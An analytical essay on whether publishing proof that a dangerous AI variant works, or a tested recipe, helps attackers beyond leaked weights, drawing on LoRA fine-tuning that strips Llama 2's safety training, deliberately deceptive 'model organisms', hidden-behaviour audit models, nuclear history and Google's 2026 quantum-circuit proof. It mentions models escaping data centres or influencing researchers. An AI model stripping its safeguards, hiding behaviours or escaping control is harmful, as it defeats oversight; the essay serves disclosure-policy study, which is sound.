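# Proof of Feasibility and Tested Recipes as Help to Attackers Beyond the Model Weights

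## What a paper on a dangerous model can give away

AI safety researchers sometimes build a harmful version of an AI model to study it, and then have to decide how much of the work to publish. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) described one such decision in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, after producing a version of Meta's chat model that almost never refused a harmful request. In their disclosure statement from October 2023, they distinguish direct misuse, in which somebody gets hold of their model and misuses it, from misuse via replication, in which somebody repeats their work and misuses the result.

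To limit direct misuse, the team kept the model's weights within their research group and took standard precautions against theft. They also thought a leak would do little extra harm, because other people had already released versions of Llama 2 that complied with most of the harmful prompts the team tried. To make replication harder, they withheld the dataset and the exact methods. They published the basic concept, the cost and the results, which they considered enough to make their point that safety training is cheap to undo. They admitted that even this "might inspire others to attempt to recreate our results".

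Restricting access to the model does not reduce that last risk. Its size depends on what a hostile reader can learn from a paper alone.

### Weights, fine-tuning and recipes

A language model consists of a program and a very long list of numbers, called weights, which together turn input text into output text. During training, the program makes predictions on a huge body of examples and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to improve its next predictions. Anyone who has the finished weights and suitable computers can run, copy and alter the model. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) stress in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that publishing weights is irreversible, because nobody can recall downloaded copies.

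Training a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Fine-tuning avoids that cost by starting with an existing model's weights and training them further on a smaller set of data. Companies and hobbyists use it to adapt general models to tasks such as legal drafting, or to languages the original developer neglected. The same procedure can give a model a harmful ability or disposition, producing a dangerous variant.

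Someone who fine-tunes a model must choose the data mix, meaning which examples to include and in what proportions. They must also choose the hyperparameters, which are settings fixed before training starts, such as how far each correction moves the model's weights and how many times the program goes through the data. Poor choices can leave the model largely unchanged, or change it so much that it writes nonsense. The data mix, the hyperparameters and the order of the steps together make up the recipe.

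### Why safety researchers build such models

Researchers make bad models on purpose because the failures people worry about most are hard to catch when they arise on their own. A model that deceives its developers competently will, almost by definition, pass their tests. *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, a post that researchers at Anthropic published in August 2023, proposes starting from cases where the deception is known because the researchers put it there. A speaker in the talk *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic* compared this to mouse studies, in which a laboratory recreates a disease to understand it. According to the post, researchers can use these models to learn what causes a failure by varying the conditions, to test remedies on a failure they know is present, and to show the results to laboratories and governments that would otherwise have only philosophical arguments to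 go on.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, used such models to test how well an automated investigator could identify hidden behaviour. They made 56 models covering 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret geopolitical loyalties. With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator's ten guesses included the right behaviour 35.5% of the time. A tool that had a second model write many varied prompts raised this to 58.0%. Measuring these success rates required models whose hidden behaviours were known in advance.

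The Anthropic post ranks these demonstrations by realism. The least realistic use models that somebody explicitly trained or instructed to behave badly, and the post calls these "merely existence proofs that a particular behavior is possible". Such a proof is of limited value to a scientist, but a person who wants the behaviour may care about little else. A more realistic demonstration, in which the behaviour appears under nearly normal training, is stronger evidence for the scientist and presumably also more encouraging to the attacker, because little steering was needed to produce it.

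### The fact, the recipe and the weights

A paper about a dangerous model variant can disclose the fact that the variant works, the recipe for making it, or its weights. A harmless example shows how these differ. Suppose a team fine-tunes a model to answer every question without using the letter "e". After nineteen failed attempts, in which the model still used the letter or wrote incoherent sentences, the twentieth version answers fluently and correctly.

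The team could let journalists type in their own questions and inspect the answers, while keeping everything else private. This would give the journalists a proof of feasibility, which is credible evidence that a result can be achieved, without the means of achieving it. A printed page of answers would be less convincing than the live session, because a person with enough time could have written the page.

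The team could instead have posted its plan before the first training run, with the data mix, the settings and the order of steps, but no results. That would have released a recipe without proof of feasibility. Readers could not have told this plan from any other plausible plan, and nineteen plausible plans failed in the example. If the team publishes the plan that worked with its results, readers have a tested recipe (some writers say "validated"), which always includes proof of feasibility.

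Finally, the team could upload the finished weights without disclosing the data and settings. Most open models are released in roughly this way. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese organisations Concordia AI and Z.AI, points out that most of the leading models called "open source" come without the training data or the training pipeline. Anyone who runs the uploaded model can see within a minute that it avoids the letter, so releasing the weights reveals this even if the team never announces it. (If a variant's behaviour is hidden, people may not notice it without a label.) Most of the recipe stays private, but perhaps not all of it. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Minder and colleagues that simple tools for inspecting a model's internals can reveal some models' fine-tuning data.

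Released weights always show that a model can be built, but a results table in a paper can also show this. If the model is dangerous rather than harmless, that table is an information hazard, meaning a risk of harm from spreading true information. The usual remedy is redaction, which means publishing the finding without the details a reader would need to repeat it. Lermen and colleagues did this. Sheshadri and colleagues, who studied milder behaviours for a different purpose, released the models, data and pipeline together.

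### Uplift, and compared with what

A real information hazard can still be tiny, so it matters how much uplift the information gives. Uplift is how much more likely, faster or cheaper an actor's success becomes, compared with what the actor could do anyway. Bengio and colleagues define an uplift study of an AI model as a comparison between how people perform a task with the model and how they perform it under a relevant baseline, such as having only the internet.

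The same subtraction works for a paper. Take an actor who wants a dangerous variant, and let *p*₀ be the chance that this actor builds one within a year if the researchers publish nothing. Let *p*₁ be the chance if they publish the fact, and *p*₂ the chance if they publish a tested recipe. The weights stay secret throughout. Then

- uplift from the fact = *p*₁ − *p*₀
- further uplift from the recipe = *p*₂ − *p*₁

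The paper may add almost nothing for attackers at either extreme. All three numbers may be close to 1 for a well-funded laboratory with bad intentions, and close to 0 for somebody who has never trained a model and will not learn. Any uplift goes to people in between, so an average over all possible attackers would hide it.

These are the chances of success for one actor who tries. Publication can also change how many people try. If it doubles the number of attempts by equally able people without changing each attempt's chance of success, the expected number of dangerous variants doubles.

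A paper's uplift depends on what an actor could do without it, which is hard to pin down. That baseline includes every other paper and model in circulation, and it changes from month to month. If a second group is about to publish the same recipe, the first group's paper does little more than bring the harm forward by a few weeks. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) discusses the choice of baseline for open models. An analyst can compare an open release with the status quo or with a more restricted release, which may be hypothetical. The second comparison also requires asking how good the restrictions really are. For a paper, the alternatives would be publishing nothing, publishing a redacted version, or giving the full version only to vetted colleagues. The meaning of a claim that the paper gives uplift depends on which of these it is compared with.

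Lermen and colleagues judged that leaking their model's weights would be nearly harmless because similar models were already public. They did not apply this comparison to replication, which by the same reasoning would be nearly pointless, at least for an attacker content with a Llama 2 that answers everything. They still withheld their methods. One good reason to do so, though they do not give it, is that a method might also work on next year's more capable models, while leaked weights become outdated.

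### The argument and its rival

The case against relying on secret weights rests on three premises:

1. Knowing that a dangerous variant works changes who tries to build one, and who persists after failing.
2. A tested recipe cuts the number of failed attempts before one succeeds.
3. Both effects remain when the researchers withhold the weights.

If all three premises hold, securing the weights deals with direct misuse but leaves some risk of replication, though that risk could be trivial. Proof that the thing can be done has almost no effect if everyone with a motive already assumed it could. A recipe saves little work where nearly any reasonable attempt succeeds, or where the hard part is tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain by practice or from colleagues and find difficult to write down. The premises also don't show that a paper should stay unpublished, since defenders read papers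 too. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) acknowledges that an adversary who learned of its finding could exploit it, but concludes that the finding is more valuable to defenders.

Withholding a model's weights does not stop readers from using what a paper has taught them, but people do reason as if it did. The 2023 Anthropic post answers the objection that its programme would create dangerous models by saying that, so long as nobody releases them publicly, the concrete risk is "just" that a model might influence its own researchers, break out of its data centre or do something else highly dangerous from a narrow deployment. It does not mention the risk that someone else could replicate the model. That omission was more excusable then than it would be for a stronger model, because the post judged the models of the day too weak to cause significant harm, and if that was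 right, copies of them would have been too weak as well.

An older and blunter reply is that a variant anyone could rebuild is not worth guarding. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues made an early form of this argument in 2019, when OpenAI was holding back the largest version of its text generator GPT-2. In *OpenGPT-2: We Replicated GPT-2 Because You Can Too*, a Brown University project, they observed that such a delay protects anyone only if the model is hard to replicate. They replicated it and released their own weights. Tse and colleagues argue more generally that a model adds minimal risk if it only reproduces capabilities already cheap and accessible elsewhere.

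This is correct as a statement about uplift, but it depends on who "anyone" is. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, who run what they can download, from skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors. An ordinary user cannot rebuild a variant that a professional team could rebuild in a week, but can download the team's version once it is uploaded. The weights may therefore help ordinary users a great deal even when they are of no use to a professional team.

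If each new release only has to be no worse than what is already out, the baseline can also rise gradually, and total risk can grow without any single release looking bad. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases in marginal risk add up. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects judging each open-weight release against the one before it, because nobody can withdraw the earlier one.

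The rival claim also leaves out when the variant became easy to rebuild. If people could already rebuild it before the paper appeared, the paper gave away nothing of value, and there was little point in guarding the weights or the recipe. If they could do so only because the paper showed that it was possible and printed the settings, then the paper provided the uplift, and researchers who cite the ease of rebuilding as a reason to release the weights are citing the effect of their own disclosure.

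## What an attacker gains from knowing that something can be done

The idea that proof of success alone helps imitators is older than the AI research it now applies to. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) includes it in a catalogue of ways true information can lead to harm. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, without a detailed specification. For example, the idea of using nuclear fission in a bomb might be all the guidance a suitably prepared developer needs to work out the details. An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to an especially potent idea or piece of data, even one already published. Bostrom counts this as a risk because there are countless ways to do harm, so an adversary faces "a vast search task" in finding the best one,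 and anyone who points to a few promising ways shortens that search.

Bostrom discusses demonstrations under idea hazards, writing that showing something is possible can make it more likely that somebody else will try to replicate it and succeed. His example is the nuclear bomb. In a comment under Convergence Analysis' *What are information hazards?*, a 2020 summary of Bostrom's paper, its writer explains that people who show they have done something also pass on the idea that it can be done. The label covers two kinds of help, though, since a developer can learn which approach to try from hearing about the use of fission, and that a bomb is possible from hearing that one has exploded.

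A published result can help attackers in other ways besides proving that something can be done, and these effects are easily mistaken for effects of the proof. Suppose the makers of the model that avoids the letter "e" let people test it and mention that they used fine-tuning rather than a filter on its output. That gives readers a hint about which approach to try. If the makers report that 97% of the answers are fluent, readers can better judge whether such a model is worth having. If a newspaper reports on the model, people who had never thought of one may start to want it. A paper that withholds its method can still have all of these effects.

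### A model of the search

Suppose an attacker thinks a goal is achievable with probability *p*. If it is achievable, each attempt succeeds with probability *s*, whatever happened in earlier attempts. If it is not, every attempt fails. An attempt costs *c*, and success is worth *V*. (This *p* is a belief, unlike the earlier *p*₀, *p*₁ and *p*₂, which were chances of actually succeeding.) The next attempt has a *p·s* chance of paying off, so the attacker makes it while

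*p · s · V* > *c*

A failure is evidence that the goal may be out of reach. By Bayes' rule, the attacker's new belief after a failure is

*p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)]

The top line is the chance that the goal is achievable but the attempt fails. The bottom line is the total chance of failure, whether or not the goal is achievable.

In an example with *s* = 0.2 and *V* = 20*c*, an attempt at a goal known to be achievable would return 0.2 × 20*c* = 4*c* on average, so an attempt is worthwhile only while *p* is above 0.25. If *p* starts at 0.30, the attacker makes a first attempt. After one failure, *p* falls to 0.24/0.94, or 0.255, which is barely enough for another try. After two failures, it is 0.215, and the attacker quits. If the goal was achievable all along, those two attempts had a 36% chance of reaching it (1 − 0.8²), which leaves a 64% chance that the attacker gives up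 on an achievable goal.

Proof of feasibility sets *p* to 1, and no number of failures can then lower it. The attacker keeps trying until an attempt succeeds, which takes five attempts on average, though a third of attackers will still have nothing after five and 11% will have nothing after ten. An attacker with time for only ten attempts therefore has an 89% chance of success, compared with 36% without the proof. All of the gain comes from attempts the attacker would otherwise not have made, since the proof doesn't make any single attempt more likely to succeed.

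The proof also raises the project's expected profit. Before it, a plan of trying up to twice had an expected profit of 0.22*c*, where *c* is the cost of one attempt. After it, the expected profit is 15*c*. Attackers who started with a *p* of 0.25 or less would not have tried before the proof, but now have the same reason to begin as everybody else.

The other kinds of information change other terms of the model. A hint about direction raises *s*, and a tested recipe usually raises it much further. A performance figure changes *V* and can lower it, so an attacker who reads that a variant works one time in ten may lose interest. An attacker can estimate *c* from a published budget, like the one Lermen and colleagues gave. Attention adds potential attackers who had never made this calculation.

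This is a simplified version of a model that economists use to study research. Halac, Kartik and Liu (2016) use the original model in *Optimal Contracts for Experimentation* to analyze how a funder should pay a researcher who learns about a project's quality while working on it. Their slides, *Contracts for Experimentation*, give the same stopping rule for the benchmark case in which the researcher's incentives are not a problem. Looking only one attempt ahead is enough here because failures always lower *p*, so an attempt that is not worth making now will not become worth making later.

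### Other ways to read a failure

The attacker in this model quits because each failure makes the next attempt look less likely to work. *Never-ending Search for Innovation* (Benkert and Letina, 2024) contrasts this standard picture with one in which at most one candidate out of many works, and every failure rules a candidate out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are ten equally likely candidates and a 30% chance that one of them works. The first candidate tried has a 3% chance. After nine failures, the chance that any candidate works has fallen to about 4%, but all of it now rests on the one candidate left, so the last attempt is slightly more likely to succeed than the first was.

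Benkert and Letina prove that a searcher in their version, who starts with the cheapest candidates and moves on to ever more expensive ones, never chooses to stop, though the pace of the search falls towards zero. Proof of feasibility would still help such a searcher, but not by preventing them from giving up too early. In the small example, it raises the first candidate's chance from 3% to 10%, which may decide whether the search starts at all, and it justifies searching faster.

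The right model depends on how much each failure rules out. Elimination works well when there are few methods to try. Somebody fine-tuning an AI model can combine data and settings in so many ways that one failure rules out almost none of them, so the simple model is probably more accurate for dangerous variants.

*Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) studies a solver who doesn't know how hard a problem is. When an approach fails, the solver can't tell whether the approach was wrong or the problem is hard and the approach needed more work. Wu shows that the best policy is then to alternate between trying new approaches and going back to abandoned ones, whereas a solver who knows the difficulty never goes back. Proof of feasibility leaves this uncertainty mostly in place, because it excludes only the extreme case in which no amount of work would succeed. An attacker still has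 to guess whether success is likely to take five attempts or five hundred. If the researchers mention that their twentieth attempt worked, they also give the attacker a rough estimate of *s*.

### The atomic bomb

Some of the strongest claims for the value of knowing that something can be done come from the early nuclear age. In *Communication, Secrecy, and Social Policy*, a book chapter from the early 1950s, the mathematician Norbert Wiener compared the scientist to a codebreaker, who most needs to know that the message is not gibberish. He wrote that a scientist who knows a problem has an answer is already "some fifty per cent of his way" towards it. He thought that the one secret of the atomic bomb that might have been kept was that it could be built, and that the United States had given this away to every potential enemy. He expected scientists anywhere who knew this to repeat the work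 within a few years.

The strategist Bernard Brodie, in *Military Demonstration and Disclosure of New Weapons* (1953), agreed that the bomb's existence was the most important single secret about it. But governments keep a weapon secret partly to avoid provoking rivals into copying it and partly to avoid making the copying easier. Brodie argued that revealing a weapon's existence provokes rivals but helps them little, because knowing that it exists is far from knowing how to produce it. In terms of the model, the disclosure raises a rival's *p*, probably raises *V*, and leaves *s* about the same.

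The Soviet bomb programme is the obvious test case, though a messy one. In the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), the historian recounts that physicists in several countries were pursuing the same line of research from 1939, with a bomb in mind as one possible use. In October 1941 a Soviet agent sent Moscow a secret British report, which concluded that a bomb was possible and could be ready in two or three years. Soviet officials did nothing with it. The German army was approaching Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the security services, apparently suspected disinformation. About a year later the physicist Igor Kurchatov read the report and judged the bomb much more feasible than he and his colleagues had thought. He took charge of a Soviet project, but it was still small in May 1945, when he and Beria were asking for 400 more people.

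On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin turned the Soviet atomic bomb project into a crash programme. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on it, most of them in mining and construction.

Much of this jump looks like a rise in *V* rather than an effect of proof of feasibility. Soviet leaders had little doubt before Hiroshima that a bomb could be built. Their agents had already supplied what was probably a detailed description of an American bomb, and had reported that a test was planned for July. But Hiroshima raised the stakes. The bomb was more destructive than Soviet leaders had expected, and according to several Soviet memoirs, Stalin already feared that the Americans would use it to shape the post-war settlement.

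Espionage also improved Soviet attempts. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, followed the American design because its makers were under pressure to finish quickly. Holloway thinks they could have built one without the intelligence, but more slowly. The four years between Hiroshima and that test therefore reflect the combined effects of knowing that a bomb was possible, the stolen design and Stalin's new priorities, and nobody can separate these effects with any confidence.

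On 12 August 1945, the American government released the Smyth Report, an official account of the Manhattan Project by the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. According to the Nuclear Museum, it outlined the development of the secret laboratories and production sites and the basic physics of the weapon. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, held back the technical details but allowed a broad account of which production methods had worked, because he thought readers could learn that much from the newspapers anyway. Critics replied that the broad account was the valuable part, since anyone who knew which methods worked would be able to find the details. The explosions had already proved that a bomb could be built, but a foreign government could use the report to decide which methods to pay for. Soviet publishers quickly brought out a careful translation.

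Brodie considered some of these disclosures gratuitous. He thought nobody would ever know how much the published material and the spying together had hastened the Soviet bomb, and he called it dogmatic to claim that they had made little difference.

One comparison counts against Wiener's fifty per cent. Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, points out that the Manhattan Project took three and a half years and that no country has built a bomb faster since, though every later one knew that it could be done. If that knowledge put a country halfway to a bomb, some of them might have beaten the Americans' time. Most had far less money and fewer scientists, so knowing may still have saved them time, but the comparison suggests that other things took up most of the years they spent. In the Soviet case, Gordin names a ruined industry and a shortage of uranium, which the Soviets still had to overcome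 after they knew that a bomb would work. An organisation under Groves controlled 97% of the world's known uranium.

American forecasts of the first Soviet bomb support the same conclusion. Gordin collects estimates that range from two years to twenty years to never. After August 1945 the forecasters knew that a bomb was possible, and they disagreed about Soviet skill, industry and raw materials.

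### The Nth Country Experiment

By the 1960s the proof was twenty years old, and American officials were asking who would act on it next. President Kennedy warned in 1963 of a world with 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. In the spring of 1964 the Lawrence Livermore laboratory started the secret Nth Country Experiment, which the National Security Archive (2025) has documented from declassified records. Livermore asked two physicists with recent doctorates to design a credible nuclear weapon using only open sources. A third joined them in 1965. The laboratory had expected the work to take one year, but it lasted until the spring of 1967.

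The participants compared themselves with the wartime scientists at Los Alamos, who had more people, more experience and a stronger motive. They wrote that their own advantages were knowing that a bomb was possible and having a large technical literature published since 1945. Livermore tried hard to avoid giving the team hints about direction. The team could communicate with its supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody's facial expression would reveal whether an idea was good.

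James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the laboratory's summary, later told officials that the experiment had been a success, and a State Department notice called the design workable. Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the Nth Country Experiment*, had warned against citing the experiment as evidence that nuclear weapons are easy to design. In the heavily censored summary he had, only the participants vouched for the design, and two reviewers thought confidence in its expected power was unwarranted. Frank's statement answers part of this objection, but the reasons for his judgment are still classified. Wellerstein also stresses that a design on paper is very far from being a bomb. Frank doubted that just any three physicists could have done it, and said this team came from the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates.

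The experiment has a simpler weakness as evidence about the value of knowing that something is possible. It had no comparison group, because Livermore could not hire a second team that had never heard of Hiroshima. The participants did keep going when one year turned into three, as the model predicts for people with a *p* of 1, but the laboratory was also paying them to. The twenty years of literature may also have helped them more than knowing that a bomb was possible.

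The 15 or 20 nuclear powers that Kennedy warned of did not appear. Every government had the same proof that a bomb could be built, yet the number of nuclear powers stayed below ten, so cost, materials and willingness must have held back far more states than doubt did. A better test would involve experts who already have the skills and the motive, and who learn that somebody has succeeded but not how. A 2026 case from cryptography comes closer to that.

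### When the fact adds little

How much a proof adds depends on what the attacker believed beforehand. The table keeps *s* = 0.2 and *V* = 20*c* and changes only the starting belief. It assumes the goal is achievable and the attacker has no deadline, so the chance of success with proof is always 100%.

| Starting *p* | Attempts before quitting | Chance of success without proof | Added by proof |
|---|---|---|---|
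| 0.20 | 0 | 0% | 100 points |
| 0.30 | 2 | 36% | 64 points |
| 0.50 | 5 | 67% | 33 points |
| 0.70 | 9 | 87% | 13 points |
| 0.90 | 15 | 96% | 4 points |
| 0.95 | 19 | 99% | 1 point |

A common objection to worrying about proof of feasibility is that attackers already think the goal is achievable. With these numbers, the objection holds when their *p* is above about 0.9. It is strongest for goals close to something people have already done. For example, compliant versions of Llama 2 were already in circulation, so a competent attacker did not need another paper to know that they were possible. The objection is weaker for a kind of variant that nobody has publicly built, since even specialists may disagree about whether training would produce it.

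Experts are also poorly placed to judge what everybody already knows. The Nuclear Museum reports that when the Nth Country participants presented their results, the results stunned civilian officials but did not surprise the scientists. The same news can change one audience's *p* a lot and another's hardly at all, and researchers deciding what to publish tend to react like the scientists.

Another objection is that the claim may be false or exaggerated, so a sensible attacker will discount it. People do doubt such claims, even true ones. Beria distrusted an accurate report partly because his spies' information seemed too good. Holloway describes how the German physicist Werner Heisenberg, interned in England, heard about Hiroshima on the six o'clock news and supposed that some dilettante had misled the Americans. He and his colleagues accepted it only after the nine o'clock news. Scepticism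 is sometimes the right response. In November 1947, nearly two years before the first Soviet test, the foreign minister Vyacheslav Molotov hinted in a speech that the atomic secret had long ceased to be a secret. Gordin notes that such claims suited the Soviet Union because they might deter an American attack.

A claim that a goal is achievable can help an attacker substantially even when the claim is doubtful. Suppose the attacker who starts at 0.30 reads a claim that is weak evidence, only twice as likely to appear if the goal is achievable as if it is not. Bayes' rule raises *p* to 0.46, and the attacker becomes willing to make five attempts instead of two. If the goal is achievable, the chance of success rises from 36% to 67%. This is about half the increase that a certain proof would produce.

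If the goal is not achievable, the claim only makes the attacker waste money, and because it is false, it is not an information hazard in Bostrom's sense. But a paper that overstates how reliably a variant works may attract attackers who would have ignored an accurate account, and they can still find the weaker version that exists. Bostrom also warns that an adversary who notices someone trying to conceal an idea may infer that it is valuable, so a conspicuous redaction can raise *p* or *V* too.

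A determined state may persist without any proof. If success is worth 1,000*c* instead of 20*c*, the attacker who starts at 0.30 makes up to 20 attempts before quitting and has a 99% chance of success if the goal is achievable, so proof adds only about one percentage point. Proof is more likely to affect when such a state succeeds. The Soviet project was nearly three years old when the Americans bombed Hiroshima, but it was still essentially laboratory work. It would presumably have produced a bomb eventually anyway. Brodie disagreed with the physicists who said that there was no secret because the Soviet Union would solve the same problems sooner or later. He replied that the difference between sooner and later could matter a great deal politically, so even a secret that will not last long may be worth keeping.

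Finally, whatever the value of *p*, the fact adds nothing for an attacker whose attempts are too unlikely to succeed to be worth making. Suppose *s* is 0.04 instead of 0.2, with *V* still at 20*c*. Even when the goal is certain to be achievable, an attempt returns 0.8*c* on average and costs *c*. This attacker has no reason to start, even if fully convinced by the proof, unless something else lowers the cost of an attempt or raises its chance of success.

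## Google's hidden quantum circuits, a test from 2026

On 31 March 2026, Google Quantum AI announced a way to break a common kind of cryptography with a future quantum computer, using far fewer computing resources than earlier methods. It published the resources the attack would need and a mathematical proof that the main component existed, but kept the component's design secret. Specialists therefore knew that the improvement was possible, but not how Google had achieved it. About two months later, one of them published his own design, which needed about the same resources.

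The target was elliptic curve cryptography, which Bitcoin and Ethereum use to check that a payment comes from the owner of the money. Each owner signs payments with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Ordinary computers cannot feasibly work out the private key from the public one. A large enough quantum computer could, using an algorithm that Peter Shor published in 1994, but nobody has built one that large. Researchers estimate the necessary size by designing the circuit, which is the full sequence of elementary operations, and counting its logical qubits and Toffoli gates. Logical qubits serve as working memory, and Toffoli gates are the slow operations that account for most of the running time.

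*Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) reported two circuits for the whole attack. One uses at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and the other uses more qubits and fewer gates. The best earlier designs needed either about twice as many qubits and 200 million gates, or slightly fewer qubits and more than 100 billion gates.

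### Why Google chose a proof

Google's quantum researchers used to publish such circuits in full, including their circuits for breaking RSA, another widely used system. Babbush and colleagues argue that this has become too risky, because hostile groups could use the circuits once the machines exist. They also thought publishing nothing would be dangerous, since people who overestimate the resources an attack needs will put off replacing the vulnerable cryptography. They didn't want to publish numbers without evidence either, because a cryptocurrency's value depends partly on public confidence, and an alarming, unsupported claim could do damage even if it was false.

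Craig Gidney, the Google researcher who found the improvement, writes in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026) that he made the discovery around June 2025 and meant to publish it as usual, but met "pushback on the wisdom of publishing". The worry was that some companies, especially hardware makers, might not replace their cryptography in time. The proof was a compromise intended to give defenders the numbers they needed for planning without giving attackers the details. Google's announcement, *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026), adds that Google had consulted the US government, and urges other research teams to do the same.

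### What the proof showed and what it hid

A zero-knowledge proof convinces people that a statement is true without revealing why. The kind Google used certifies that a public program, run on a secret input, gave a particular output. *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*, an article from the security company Trail of Bits, gives the example of a program that adds two numbers. Somebody can prove that the program returned 5 without revealing whether the inputs were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

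Google's secret input was its circuit. The program simulated the circuit on 9,024 test problems, checked the answers, and counted the qubits and gates. Each problem was a point addition, an arithmetic operation that the full attack repeats 28 times and that accounts for nearly all of its computation. The proof for the smaller circuit shows that Google has a point-addition circuit with at most 1,175 qubits and 2.7 million Toffoli gates that solved every test problem.

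The program generated the test problems from the circuit's own data, so Google could not pick easy ones. A circuit that failed on more than 1% of inputs would pass all 9,024 tests with probability at most 0.99⁹⁰²⁴, about 1 in 2¹³⁰. Shor's algorithm tolerates occasional mistakes, so a circuit that is right at least 99% of the time is good enough. Anyone can then work out how many gates the whole attack needs. The total is 28 × 2.9 million, or about 81 million, where the 2.9 million includes about 0.2 million gates for looking up stored values. This is within the announced 90 million.

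Babbush and colleagues acknowledge that the statement they proved still reveals two features of their general approach, which they considered harmless because recent work by other groups shared them. Keegan Ryan of Trail of Bits, who says he asked Google's team naive questions about quantum algorithms, also compared the published resource figures with earlier designs. He identified a source of wasted qubits that Google would have had to eliminate if it had started from one of those designs. Google had therefore released a proof of feasibility, a performance figure and some hints about its approach.

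### A forged proof and a matching circuit

Two weeks after the announcement, Ryan published his own proof for a supposed circuit with 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates. Google's verification software accepted it. Ryan had found bugs in the program that tested the circuits, and they let him claim any gate count he liked. Google fixed the bugs, and Trail of Bits said Google's scientific claims were unaffected.

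Until then, however, no one could tell from the proof alone whether the advance was real or fake. People who believed Google during those two weeks were relying, knowingly or not, on the team's reputation. An announcement from the same team without a proof would probably have convinced most specialists almost as well.

André Schrottenloher, a researcher at the French computer science institute Inria, matched Google's result at the beginning of June. His paper, *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026), describes a circuit with 1,192 qubits, compared with Google's 1,175, and reports 6.5% to 10% fewer Toffoli gates. He released the full design and the code, as earlier researchers in the field had done, and wrote that a full discussion of Google's arguments for secrecy was outside the paper's scope.

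### Gidney's case against the proof

Gidney congratulated Schrottenloher and admitted he had never expected the secret to last the year. He gave three reasons to expect this kind of disclosure to fail in the future.

Announcing a secret attracts attention to it, which is often called the Streisand effect. Quantum computing is a tiny field, and Gidney thought wide publicity could easily multiply the number of people working on a problem by a hundred. As a direct result of Google's paper, people were already setting up a public contest to improve the circuits.

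He also argued that knowing a solution exists is sometimes enough to find it. His example is George Dantzig, who solved two open problems in statistics because he thought they were homework. In the search model, Dantzig had no reason to doubt that the problems were solvable, so he had no reason to give up. But a student can also assume that a homework problem has a fairly short solution that uses methods from the course. Gidney adds that the hard part is often knowing to work on a problem at all, which concerns where people direct their attention.

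The last reason is the risk of coercion. A zero-knowledge proof hides the secret but identifies the people who know it, and an attacker could threaten them. Gidney wrote that publishing such a proof would be "idiotic" if quantum computers capable of the attack already existed. A redacted paper that names its authors creates the same risk.

He concluded that "we should just publish openly." His reasons only partly support this. The proof draws attention and reveals that a solution exists, which are drawbacks compared with silence. Open publication has the same drawbacks and also gives everyone the method on the first day. Only the coercion argument directly favours openness over the proof, because nobody needs to threaten researchers for something they have already published. The rest of the case for openness depends on whether the proof delays attackers long enough to matter, and on how much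 defenders gain from seeing the details.

### What made the match possible

In the *Scientific American* article *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results*, Bischoff wrote that Google's secrecy "backfired". The sequence of events suggests this, but Schrottenloher had more information than the announcement gave.

Google had published the key technique about four months before the announcement, in a paper on a different quantum algorithm. The technique works for both algorithms because much of the computation in each is the same kind of multiplication. Gidney says that his team knew anyone could unmask the circuits by reading its earlier papers and putting "two and two together". Schrottenloher did so, and he credits the earlier work for his paper's main idea. The case is therefore not a clean test of releasing a fact without a recipe, because a large part of the recipe was already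 in print, though nobody had labelled it as a way to attack elliptic curves. The announcement may have been largely an attention hazard, giving specialists a reason to look again at something already public.

Schrottenloher was also unusually well prepared, having co-written the paper with the previous lowest qubit count for the same problem (Ivezic 2026, *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved*). That design used a compressed version of Shor's algorithm and needed a vast number of gates. Schrottenloher remarks that Google's paper was explicit about using the standard version instead. This detail was trivial to most readers, but he learned from it that a different approach from his own group's had produced the better result.

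The proof seems to have removed little doubt. Two days after the announcement, Marcel Tiepelt wrote in *Improved quantum attack on ECDSA from Google?* (2026), a mailing-list discussion among cryptographers, that he found the results "not so surprising". Researchers had recently achieved similar savings in attacks on RSA, and he guessed that Google had used similar methods. If other specialists shared his view, they already thought a large improvement was achievable. The exact figures may have helped them more than confirmation that it was possible, because someone whose design needs 2,000 qubits might reasonably consider it finished until they learn that another team needed only 1,175.

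The timing is weaker evidence than it looks. For about four months after Google published the technique, nobody else published matching circuits. Then Google made its announcement, and a match appeared within two months. But if the announcement had no effect, and exactly one match was equally likely to appear in any of those six months, there would still be a one-in-three chance of it appearing in the last two. Somebody may also have found the improvement earlier and said nothing, as Gidney did for most of a year.

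Other groups were working on the problem before Google's announcement. Ryan mentions a preprint by Han Luo and colleagues on saving qubits in the same arithmetic, which appeared days after the announcement, too soon to be a response to it. This suggests that somebody would eventually have matched Google without the announcement, though nobody can say whether it would have taken three months or three years. In a later case, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Identified, OpenAI Reproduced Elliptic-Curve Weakness* (2026), Anthropic found a weakness in elliptic curve cryptography in October 2026 and OpenAI reproduced much of the result in November. This isn't evidence about how much it helps to know that a result is possible unless OpenAI had heard of the finding before it started.

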